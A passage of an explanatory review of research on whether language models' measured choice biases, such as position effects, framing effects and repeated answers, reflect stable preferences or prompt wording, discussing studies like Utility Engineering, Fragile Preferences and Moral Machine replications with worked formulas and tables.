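# Do language models' measured decision biases reflect real preferences or the wording of the prompt?

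## What a decision bias means when no answer is correct

A decision bias in a language model is a systematic lean in its choices. Researchers look for one by giving a model a choice hundreds or thousands of times and counting the answers. Often the choice has no correct answer, such as which of two names is nicer or whether to take a gamble or a sure sum. The counts still come out lopsided, which may be due to the model or to how the researchers asked the question. The difference matters to anyone who asks a model for advice, and to researchers who want to know whether these systems have values of their own. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is in preprints.

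In a simple case, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models which of two baby names they preferred, showing each pair in both orders and under 50 wordings of the question. An indifferent model would pick each name about half the time. Averaged over many pairs, the name more common among babies born in 2020 won between 65% and 75% of comparisons, depending on the model. One model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, also chose whichever name came first 82% of the time. That looks like an artefact of layout, while the lean towards names common in 2020 looks like a taste. Asking about one pair in one order would not have been enough to tell the two apart.

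### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. As the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the system then selects one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the longer text through the model again. Sampling is the random draw from those probabilities, and it means the same prompt can produce "Olivia" on one run and "Margaret" on the next, even though the model has not changed.

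A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the raw score the model gives to token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two names, and Olivia has a 70% chance at $T=1$. Her chance rises to about 84% at $T=0.5$ and passes 99.9% at $T=0.1$, while at $T=2$ it falls to about 60%. The model's scores are the same throughout. Readers therefore can't infer much about the strength of a model's lean from a report that it gave the same answer 99% of the time, unless the report also gives the temperature.

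In practice, temperature can matter less than this arithmetic suggests. When Blumer and colleagues reran their comparisons at temperatures of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1, the win rate of recently popular names in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 72%, 72% and 73%. A plausible reason is that the answer was already nearly certain for a given pair, order and wording, so lowering the temperature changed little. Shifts in opposite directions on different pairs could also have cancelled out.

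At any temperature, the probability that a model says "Olivia" depends on both the model and the prompt. Any measured bias therefore describes how the model responds to a particular prompt, and attributing it to the model alone takes more work.

### What the missing answer key takes away

When a question has a correct answer, bias is the average distance from it. If a model's estimates of boiling points run five degrees high on average, its bias is five degrees, and rewording the question doesn't change the correct answer. Alexander and Kling (2026) point out in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that accuracy is undefined when a question has no correct answer. They borrow their methods from the branch of economics that surveys people about goods no market sells, such as cleaner rivers, and that has never had true values to check the responses against. Without a correct answer, a model's choices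 can be compared only with what indifference would produce, what consistency would require, or another measurement of the same thing.

The easiest standard to apply is indifference, which treats any departure from an even split between equally valid answers as a bias. *B-score* (2025) counts an answer as biased if a model chooses it more often than other equally valid answers, but does not count repetition as bias when only one answer is correct. This use of the word "bias" is purely statistical, and Blumer and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not mean a reasoning error. A person or model that picks Olivia over Margaret every time has not made a mistake.

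Consistency is a stricter standard because the answers have to fit together. Alexander and Kling had six models advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy, with annual taxes ranging from $20 to $3,000. Nobody knows what the cleaner water is really worth, but the share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, including those at $3,000 a year for five years on a household income of $75,000. The two newest models passed every such test that the economists could score. Passing shows only that the answers are coherent, because a model that applied a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, would also pass.

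In a separate round of the same study, the economists asked Haiku for the highest tax the household should accept, rather than a yes or no. Its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household in that version was richer. The two formats gave conflicting results, but the conflict does not show which is closer to a real preference. The voting prompt also always listed "No" before "Yes", and the economists had not yet tested the reverse order, so part of the steady yes vote could come from the ballot's layout or wording.

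### Tilts and contrasts

Researchers use "bias" for two different things, which call for opposite treatment. A tilt is a departure from an even split on a single question, such as when a model picks Olivia 70% of the time instead of 50%. A contrast is a difference in responses between two wordings of the same choice. The best-known contrast is the framing effect, in which people judge an operation more favourably when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

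If a tilt, such as the lean towards Olivia, appears under one phrasing and vanishes under the next, a researcher can average over many phrasings to see how much of it remains. For a contrast, averaging across the two frames hides the effect being measured. Suppose a model recommends the operation 85% of the time under the "survive" wording and 25% of the time under the "die" wording. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference, but the framing effect is 60 percentage points. A researcher can measure that effect by averaging within each frame, over things such as option order and incidental phrasing, and then subtracting one frame's average from the other's.

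The size of a framing effect can itself depend on the text around both frames. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) included a prompt that told models to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases. With that prompt, the models showed strong effects on every choice problem, including two on which the human participants had shown none. The models did respond differently to the two frames, but this is poor evidence of how they behave without the instruction.

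### The behavioural prior and who defines it

If each prompt gives its own choice probability, the natural summary of a tilt is an average over prompts. The behavioural prior is that average:

$$b(A) = \sum_w q(w)\,P(A \mid w)$$

Here $P(A \mid w)$ is the probability that the model picks option $A$ under prompt $w$, and $q(w)$ is the weight given to that prompt. The prompt population consists of all the wordings, orders and labels that supposedly pose the same question, together with their weights. Researchers have to specify this population themselves, because the model doesn't determine which prompts belong in it.

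"Choice bias", the strong repetition of one answer among many valid ones, can depend on how the question is asked. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked each question 30 times directly and then once in each of 30 everyday scenarios. When told to choose a random popular butterfly, a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-SFT, answered "Monarch" every time, and it gave the same answer in 93% of the scenarios. Asked directly for a random number, it said 42 on 73% of runs. In the scenarios, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket, 42 fell to 13% and the most common answer was 3.

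Whether the model leans towards 42 depends on which prompts are counted. The prior is 73% for the direct prompt alone, 13% for the scenarios alone, and 43% for an equal mix of the two. The result for butterfly hardly changes under any of these choices. Across 4,442 questions and four models, Vo and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the strong leans remained when the scenario changed, and they think the rest are better understood as prompt sensitivity than as stable preference.

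That reading holds only if the scenarios amount to the same question as the direct prompt, and some arguably do not. One butterfly scenario is about which species should go on the front of a birthday invitation, and a model that named a different butterfly there might be responding sensibly to the occasion. The same problem arises with narrower sets of prompts. Blumer and colleagues had a language model write their 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?", including one about which name the model "would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered that one with the name that came first in the alphabet. A reader may well think this paraphrase is about sorting and should not have been in the set, but that judgement depends on what the question means and can't be made by counting answers.

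*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested whether including a research paper's abstract in the prompt changed how models accepted or rejected gambles. ChatGPT accepted 105% more gambles with the abstract of a paper that had found no significant loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains) than with the abstract of another paper on the subject. For the Chinese model Qwen, the difference was 9%. ChatGPT would therefore have very different priors for the same gambles depending on whether the population includes such material.

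### Where a lean can come from

A lean in the counts has four possible sources. For two options $A$ and $B$ under a prompt $w$, three of them fit in one line:

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid w)}{P(B \mid w)} = c_{AB} + f_w + g_{AB,w}$$

The term $c_{AB}$ is the effect of the options' content, such as the appeal of a recent name. The term $f_w$ is the effect of the prompt's form, which favours whichever option is in a certain position or has a certain label. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found such an effect in earlier models, where small ones in particular favoured whichever survey answer was labelled "A". Swapping the order of the options exposes a position effect.

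The interaction, $g_{AB,w}$, is whatever depends on the combination of these options and this prompt. The effect of the "put first" wording belongs here because it made alphabetical order decisive when most other wordings did not. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that prompts shape which task a model infers. A model that infers a different task will attend to different features of the options. Even position effects depend on what the options are. In tests by Blumer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-shown option 82% of the time for names, 63% for numbers and 51% for fictional cities, so a single correction for its position bias would be wrong for at least two of the three.

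The remaining source is sampling noise, which enters when a researcher estimates a probability from a finite number of draws. With 30 draws from a model evenly split between two answers, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Vo and colleagues call a question biased if at least 20 of 30 answers agree. On a question with exactly two options, an indifferent model would meet that threshold by chance about one time in ten. Their questions are open-ended and mostly have many possible answers, so false alarms should be rarer. More draws reduce the noise but leave the other terms unchanged, so a thousand repetitions of one prompt give a precise estimate of a number that still combines the effects of content and form.

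### Three things "real preference" can mean

If a lean survives all this, whether it is a real preference depends on how "preference" is defined, and there is no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that different disciplines analyse the concept differently. In work on language models, it helps to separate three claims, each stronger than the last.

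In the weakest sense, a model has a preference if it has a stable tendency to choose one thing over another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences this way, as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, partly to avoid questions about consciousness. They also estimate each model's position bias and remove it from the scores. Some economists would consider such a tendency enough to count as a preference. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the view that preferences only re-describe what people do. They defend the opposing view, that preferences are real phenomena behind behaviour, much as electrons are behind the readings on an instrument.

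A stronger claim is that the tendency guides action outside the choice format. Wang and colleagues partly test this by making each model carry out the task it picks, so that the choice has a consequence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, went further by testing whether models write better when a preferred outcome is at stake. The rankings they inferred from seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays and other texts in a mock competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Blind judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome over the one written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Direct appeals to do good work clearly raised quality, so the judges could detect a difference. The experiment tested only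 effort at writing, and a ranking might still guide other kinds of action.

The strongest claim is that the model wants something and acts to get it, as a person who wants a quiet evening turns down an invitation. How much this claim adds to weaker ones depends on one's theory of desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On that account, a tendency would be a desire if it guided the model's actions widely enough, in light of what the model took to be true. Representationalist theories also require a certain internal structure, and counting a model's choices cannot show whether it has that structure. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit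 of goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

Researchers have drawn three broad conclusions from the biases they measure. The first is that models have stable preferences and prompts add noise. *Mind the Gap* (2026) credits Mazeika and colleagues with the best-known version of this view, in which coherent value systems emerge as models grow. The second is that the prompt produces the measured preference, so averaging over prompts doesn't reveal a preference the model already had. The third is that models have several real preferences, and the context determines which ones a given prompt brings out.

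## The view that models have stable preferences and prompts add noise

People give different answers to the same question on different days, but economists still treat them as having preferences. Economists assume that each person has a fairly steady ranking with random variation on top, and they estimate the ranking by averaging over many choices. Under the same assumption, a language model already has a ranking before it is asked a question, and the prompt's wording, order and labels change individual answers without creating the ranking.

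Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models thousands of questions comparing two options and checked whether each model's answers fitted on a single scale. This tested the opposing idea, that a model's leanings are haphazard scraps of training data. If they were, its answers to separate questions would have no particular reason to fit together. A model might rank a kayak above a coffee mug and the mug above a job as a fry cook, then rank the job above the kayak.

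### From pairs of outcomes to a scale

The team, led by the Center for AI Safety, wrote 500 one-line descriptions of possible events. Some are personal ("You receive a kayak"), and others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. The researchers showed a model two outcomes as options A and B, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and allowed only a letter in reply. For most experiments they asked ten times in each order, at a temperature of 1.0. A model that picked the kayak in 14 of the 20 answers had a 70% choice probability for it. The main results therefore used only two prompts per pair, equally weighted and differing only in the order of the options.

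Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about at that rate, so the default procedure covers roughly 9,000. It starts with random pairs, then concentrates on outcomes it has compared least often and on pairs with close estimated scores, which are the hardest to order.

To turn the choice frequencies into scores, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome a hidden score that varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability that outcome $i$ beats outcome $j$ is

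$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average utility of outcome $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its score. The numerator is the difference between the two averages, and the denominator is the typical size of the noise in that difference. $\Phi$, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts the ratio into a probability. Ratios of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 50%, about 84% and about 98%.

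In an invented example, the kayak has an average utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the coffee mug has an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The gap is 0.5 and the noise is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$, so the kayak wins with probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69%. If both standard deviations doubled, the same gap would give only 60%. If the job as a fry cook has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the formula gives the kayak an 84% chance of beating it, even if nobody has ever asked the model to compare them. Predictions like this make the approach testable, because unrelated answers would not support them.

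### How coherent the choices were

The main test was to hold some pairs back, fit the scores to the rest, and see whether the scores predicted which outcome the model had favoured in the missing pairs. For OpenAI's GPT-4o they did so 92.0% of the time. In the version of the paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues compared this with a simulated model that answered at random, for which the figure was 50.3%. GPT-4o was also far more decisive. It gave its favoured option 90.3% of its answers on average, against 58.7% for the random answerer. (The random figure is above 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split exactly ten to ten.)

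More capable models had more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and this score had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on held-out pairs. More capable models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers the kayak to the mug, the mug to the job and the job to the kayak. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while Mazeika and colleagues report a rate below 1% for the largest models.

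They also tested whether the scores behaved like utilities in decision theory. The utility of a gamble should equal the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and more capable models came closer to that. In open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum to save from a fire, the largest models named their own top-scoring option more than 60% of the time. This result is useful because it tests the ranking outside the A-or-B format used to measure it. However, Zhou and Ackerman found no effect of preferred outcomes on writing effort, which suggests that the ranking applies to a limited range of behavior.

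The strongest models in the study date from 2024, so its figures do not describe current models. The choice of outcomes may also inflate the measured fit. Almost any sensible ranking puts an asteroid impact near the bottom and a gift of $500,000 near the top, so many comparisons are easy to predict.

The tests of wording call for similar caution. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long stretches of software code. In GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another. This is evidence that the ranking survives changes of form, at least in two models from one company. But two rankings can correlate strongly even if many neighbouring outcomes swap positions, provided both run from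 an asteroid impact at the bottom to a large gift at the top. The wording could therefore still decide the answer when a user asks about two neighbouring outcomes.

### A model that always answers "A"

The order of the options posed a bigger problem than the wording. On some pairs, models gave the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B".

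Their explanation is that the repeated letter is a placeholder for indifference. A forced choice has no "no preference" option, so an indifferent model could alternate at random or always answer "A". Averaging over both orders treats the two habits alike. If the model answers "A" ten times with the kayak first and ten times with the mug first, each item is chosen ten times. The result is 50–50, which is how a random utility model represents indifference.

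Their example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. At $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders of the options. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. So the model chose by content when one option was clearly better, and by position at $3,000.

If the explanation is right, position effects should grow as the gap in utility shrinks. Plotting the size of the position effect against the utility gap over many pairs would test this directly. In their appendix on order, Mazeika and colleagues instead give the car example and an indirect test. They fitted utilities with and without averaging over the two orders, and the averaged version predicted held-out choices much better across a wide range of models. They call this strong evidence that always answering "A" is a learned way of signalling neutrality.

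The result shows that averaging removes an effect unrelated to the ranking, but not that the effect is indifference. If the model had a fixed bias toward the first option, regardless of what the options contained, it would choose the first option when the two were close in value and the better one when they were far apart, as with the car. Averaging would improve the fit in that case too.

The difference matters because averaging over both orders can hide a real preference when there is a fixed push toward the first option. With the content term $c$ and the form term $f$ from the earlier log-odds formula, and no interaction, the log odds of choosing an option are $c + f$ when it comes first and $c - f$ when it comes second. If $c = 1$ and $f = 4$, a model picks the option 99% of the time when it comes first and 5% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference,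 but without the push the model would pick the option 73% of the time.

A finer scale of prices would help separate the two explanations. A model that is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" at $3,100 and at $4,000, exact indifference could not explain its answers. Mazeika and colleagues describe the middle range more loosely, as "a lack of strong opinion", and under that description the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

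### Is order just another source of noise?

The appendix responded to critics who had pointed out online that, in several cases, the order of the options affected a model's answer more than the options themselves. The critics accepted that averaging over both orders protected the overall results. But they worried that a preference that changes with the layout must be weak, and that the experiment might be measuring habits of answering multiple-choice questions instead of values.

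Defenders replied that a random utility model already allows for order effects, because its variance term covers everything that makes a choice vary from one occasion to the next. They saw no reason to treat order separately.

The reply works for the averaged data, but only because the researchers show both orders equally often, which makes the position effect behave like noise. In the Thurstonian model, noise can raise a score on one occasion and lower it on the next. A position effect pushes the score the same way whenever the layout is the same, so someone who asks a model once, with the car listed first, gets the full effect.

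One defender also argued that utility variance, including order effects, falls as models grow. The better evidence for this is that larger models were more decisive across both orders, which leaves less room for position to matter. The chart he had in mind is weaker evidence because it plots how much utilities differ between models with similar exam scores. Those differences could shrink while each model remained as erratic as before.

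Small errors in the utilities have large consequences for the study's most startling result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o never stated that ratio. The researchers asked it to compare outcomes involving different numbers of people and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that country. The exchange rate is the ratio between the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same height. If both curves have the same slope $a$, the rate is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their constants $b$. For example, if the slope were 0.5, a difference of 1.15 would give a rate of about ten to one, and a difference of 0.8 would give about five to one. The curves fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely, and they may well be right about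 which country's lives the model values more. The size of the ratio is much less reliable, because it magnifies any distortion in comparisons between outcomes of similar value, and the order of the options affects those comparisons most.

### Changing the model and changing the prompt

If each model has its own stable preferences, changing the model should alter the answers more than changing the prompt does. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, a preprint on nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

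They did not ask for choices. Each prompt described a traveller and a departure airport, listed 300 American airports, and told the model to write down the probability of a trip to each one. The researchers ran prompts up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2, and they repeated parts of the study with 300 restaurants and 300 household products. To compare two sets of probabilities they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have no destination in common. These are their averages for air travel:

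| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B and Llama 405B | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B and Llama 70B | 0.47 |
| Llama 70B and Llama 405B | 0.36 |
| Travellers of different ages | 0.33 |
| Regional airport and large hub | 0.31 |
| Travellers with different education | 0.26 |
| Traveller described and not described | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B, same prompt run again | 0.48 |
| Llama 70B, same prompt run again | 0.17 |
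| Llama 405B, same prompt run again | 0.15 |

The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Changing the model produces the largest figures in the first seven rows, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model is the main influence on the result.

The last three rows, however, show that two runs of the 8B model on the same prompt differed about as much as the 8B model differed from the larger models, so the two highest figures could largely reflect sampling noise. The gap between the 70B and 405B models is about twice their run-to-run variation and looks real. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its confidence interval overlaps with those for age and type of airport, so the data do not establish that it is larger than either.

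The Qwen and Mistral results support the same conclusion. On a single prompt, models of different sizes within those families differed by 0.14 to 0.28, and the Llama models differed by 0.17 to 0.33. The prompt changes in the table produced differences in almost the same range.

Most of these changes did not come from rewording the prompt either. A 70-year-old and a 20-year-old might reasonably fly to different places, so a model that adjusts to the traveller's age is responding to the question. Huang and colleagues did test five paraphrases, and summary figures such as the number of destinations and the share of the top five varied by about 10% between them. Those figures can stay the same while the chosen airports change, and they are on a different scale from the divergences. Rewording plausibly matters less than changing the traveller or the model, but the study does not compare them directly.

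The written probabilities are also closer to a forecast of what an imagined traveller would do than to the model's own tendency to choose. When asked to name a single destination from Indianapolis, Llama 70B chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 runs at a temperature of 0.2 and in 97% of runs at a temperature of 1.0. When asked for probabilities, it spread them over about 35 airports.

The study does support the more modest point that each of the larger models has favourites that recur from run to run. Different models do not always share those favourites. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities became more alike as models grew more capable, even across companies, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. But Huang and colleagues found that the 70B and 405B Llama models disagreed about the most likely destination for 70% of the travellers. Models that agree that curing disease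 is better than a shutdown of the federal government may still have little reason to agree about airports.

### What coherence leaves open

Any procedure that scores each option separately and picks the one with the higher score will produce a consistent ranking. A short program that counted cheerful words in each description would never rank a kayak above a mug, the mug above a job, and the job above the kayak. A Thurstonian model would fit its choices well, but nobody would say the program wanted any of the options. A few learned rules of thumb could make a language model's choices consistent in the same way, as they could in Alexander and Kling's tax votes.

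The score can also mix values with beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues note that their prompts describe observations about the world without saying what the world was like before. A model that believes cancer has already been cured might give a low score to news of a cure. That score would be stable but would be weak evidence of how much the model valued the cure.

A model that consistently imitated someone would pass the same tests, and the study contains an example. To compare models with politicians, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as a named person, with an opening such as "You are Joe Biden", and computed utilities from the replies. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. One model therefore produced several orderly but very different rankings, depending on the name in the prompt. The ranking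 without a name in the prompt could also be an imitation, of the helpful assistant that developers train models to play. A defender of stable preferences can answer that this is still the ranking most users encounter, and that its effects on their decisions do not depend on where it came from.

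## The view that the prompt produces the measured preference

If swapping two résumés on the page changes which one a language model recommends, the recommendation is poor evidence about the résumés. Critics of the view that models have stable preferences think much of the published evidence has this flaw. Their criticism has a strong and a weak form, and the evidence for the weak form is much better.

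The strong version of this view is that when no answer is correct, a model has no tendency beyond what the prompt produces. In the earlier log-odds formula, the content term $c_{AB}$ would be zero. A model asked to choose between Olivia and Margaret under a balanced mix of orders, labels and wordings would pick each name about half the time. The weak version is that a tendency exists, but published scores mostly reflect the prompt. The model might pick Olivia 60% of the time over the whole mix, but 95% of the time under one prompt and 20% under another. A researcher who used only one of those two prompts would report a misleading number.

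### An early experiment with lists of countries

Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia gave language models three lists of five countries and asked whether the second or the third list was more like the first. According to Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), they used 5,447 prompts that varied the order, the labels, the framing and whether the model had to justify its answer. The models chose the first-listed option 63% of the time and the option labelled "B" over the one labelled "C" 74% of the time. Telling the models that order didn't matter made no significant difference. The models included GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

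When Brucks and Toubia combined the answers to several randomised prompts, the rate of choosing the first option fell to 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama. Columbia Business School presents this as a way to eliminate the bias. But if each list comes first equally often, the effect of position cancels out whether or not the model has any view about the countries, so the result is compatible with both a real preference and one produced by the prompt.

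Some of this lean depends on the particular wording. Blumer and colleagues found that a prompt that favoured the first option for names was likely to favour it for cities too. Prompts phrased as commands seemed to push models further towards the first option, while prompts with a parenthetical may have pushed them towards the second, at least when the options were words. These effects of phrasing carry over from one subject to another, as the weak thesis would predict.

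### Résumés and paint colours

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, studied position effects in two different tasks. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to pick the stronger of two job candidates and the better of two paint colours for a child's room. Both the résumés and the colours came in four tiers of quality. For GPT-4o mini, the top tier of colours included Soft Sky Blue and the bottom tier included Obsidian. The researchers paired options of similar quality within each tier and showed each pair in both orders. They later repeated the colour task with a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

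These are the percentages of choices that went to the first option at a temperature of 1:

| Model and task | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
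| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

The models favoured the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones. With three options, their preference generally shifted from the first towards the middle or the last as quality fell. Yin and colleagues know of no similar pattern in people. They speculate that a model compares each option with a reference point learned in training, which would make the first option more attractive if it is above that point and less attractive if it is below. They acknowledge that this doesn't easily explain a preference for the middle option.

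Because of this shift, correcting for position based on strong résumés would make the error worse for weak ones. Position may decide which of two weak candidates wins, but the shift shows that the models also responded to content, because the position they favoured changed as quality fell.

Order also mattered more than gender. In comparisons between a man and a woman, GPT-4o mini chose the candidate in the favoured position 93% of the time and the woman only about 55% of the time. For résumés in the bottom tier, all three models chose the second candidate at least 99% of the time. This is a clear illustration of the weak thesis, because a researcher who used only those résumés and always listed the woman second would have reported an almost total preference for women.

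### When order overrides a preference

A defender of stable preferences can reply that a model falls back on position only when it is indifferent, as Mazeika and colleagues suggested. Yin and colleagues tested this by comparing answers at two temperatures. At a temperature of 0, where answers barely vary, even a small push from position can decide every choice. At a temperature of 1, a weak preference can show up in the counts. The researchers sorted pairs into three groups:

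- A preference is robust if the same option wins in both orders at 0 and wins more than half of all choices at 1.
- A preference is fragile if position decides the answer at 0, but one option wins more than half of all choices at 1.
- The model is indifferent if position decides the answer at 0 and the choices at 1 split evenly.

They give an example with made-up utilities. Suppose option $a$ is worth 5 to the model, option $b$ is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses whichever option comes first, so it looks indifferent even though it prefers $b$. Now suppose a temperature of 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. Then the model chooses $b$ 87.5% of the time when $b$ comes first and 37.5% of the time when it comes second, or 62.5% overall, which reveals the preference.

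At a temperature of 0, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time on all twelve colour pairs. At a temperature of 1, with 600 comparisons per pair, they showed a statistically significant preference on eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of twelve résumé pairs.

Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy in 65% of the 600 comparisons. At a temperature of 0, however, it chose whichever colour came second, even when that was burgundy. Yin and colleagues describe this as choosing a strictly inferior option. "Inferior" here refers to the model's own pooled choices and doesn't imply that burgundy is a worse colour for a child's room.

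An indifferent model would choose each colour equally often when it was listed in the same position. Llama's first-option rate of 16% on this pair, combined with the 65% figure, implies that it chose hot pink about 99% of the time and burgundy only about 69% of the time when each was listed second. Position had a large effect, but the model wasn't indifferent. Researchers therefore can't treat every position effect as a tie, because even a model that always picks the same position may have a preference.

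Most of the preferences were small. In five of the eight colour pairs, the favoured colour won 56% of the time or less, which one could reasonably call near-indifference. Yin and colleagues also chose pairs that were hard to choose between, so their results don't show how often order overrides a preference in ordinary use. Some pairs did look like real ties, such as the résumé pairs, where Claude 3 Haiku split its choices almost evenly in every tier.

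The results support the weak thesis and count against the strong one, as does a preference for certain names that Yin and colleagues found by accident. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, even though the researchers had balanced the order and swapped the résumés between the two names.

### Moral dilemmas with different labels

In the Moral Machine experiment, members of the public decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto (2024) gave such dilemmas to language models and reported that most models, like most people, favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B on 50,000 dilemmas and then changed the form of the prompt.

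Reversing the labels, swapping the scenarios, and replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" each changed the measured preferences. The letters had the largest effect. With them, Llama 2 7B almost always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

A model that always answers "(B)" can appear to have moral preferences if the order of the options is unbalanced. Oh and Demberg traced this problem to the program that generated the dilemmas, which made the option favouring the larger group Case 1 about 75% of the time. It did the same with the options favouring men, older people and people of higher status. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore have seemed to value these groups more, and one that always chose Case 2 would have seemed to have the opposite preferences.

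This is the main reason Oh and Demberg suspect that earlier researchers over-interpreted their results. They also object to attributing moral values to a model based on a single prompt format. When they balanced the dilemmas, two versions of the small model OLMo chose Case 2 at least 95% of the time and showed almost no preference on many moral dimensions. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, still had preferences on several dimensions, but many differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

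Oh and Demberg then compared answers across sixteen prompt formats, with changes as small as a different separator or a question mark. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer under all sixteen formats for 12.6% of the dilemmas, and Llama 2 7B did so for none. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas.

That conclusion is stronger than the results support. A model guessing at random between two options would give sixteen matching answers about once in 33,000 dilemmas, so 12.6% is far above chance. Oh and Demberg also ran a control in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters, yet it gave matching answers across all sixteen formats on only 65% of the items. Part of the inconsistency came from a format that listed "(B)" before "(A)", which Oh and Demberg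 think may have been unfamiliar to the models.

On these dilemmas, Llama 2 7B comes close to what the strong thesis predicts. Llama 3.1 70B fits the weak thesis better, because it was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets.

### Surveys of cultural values

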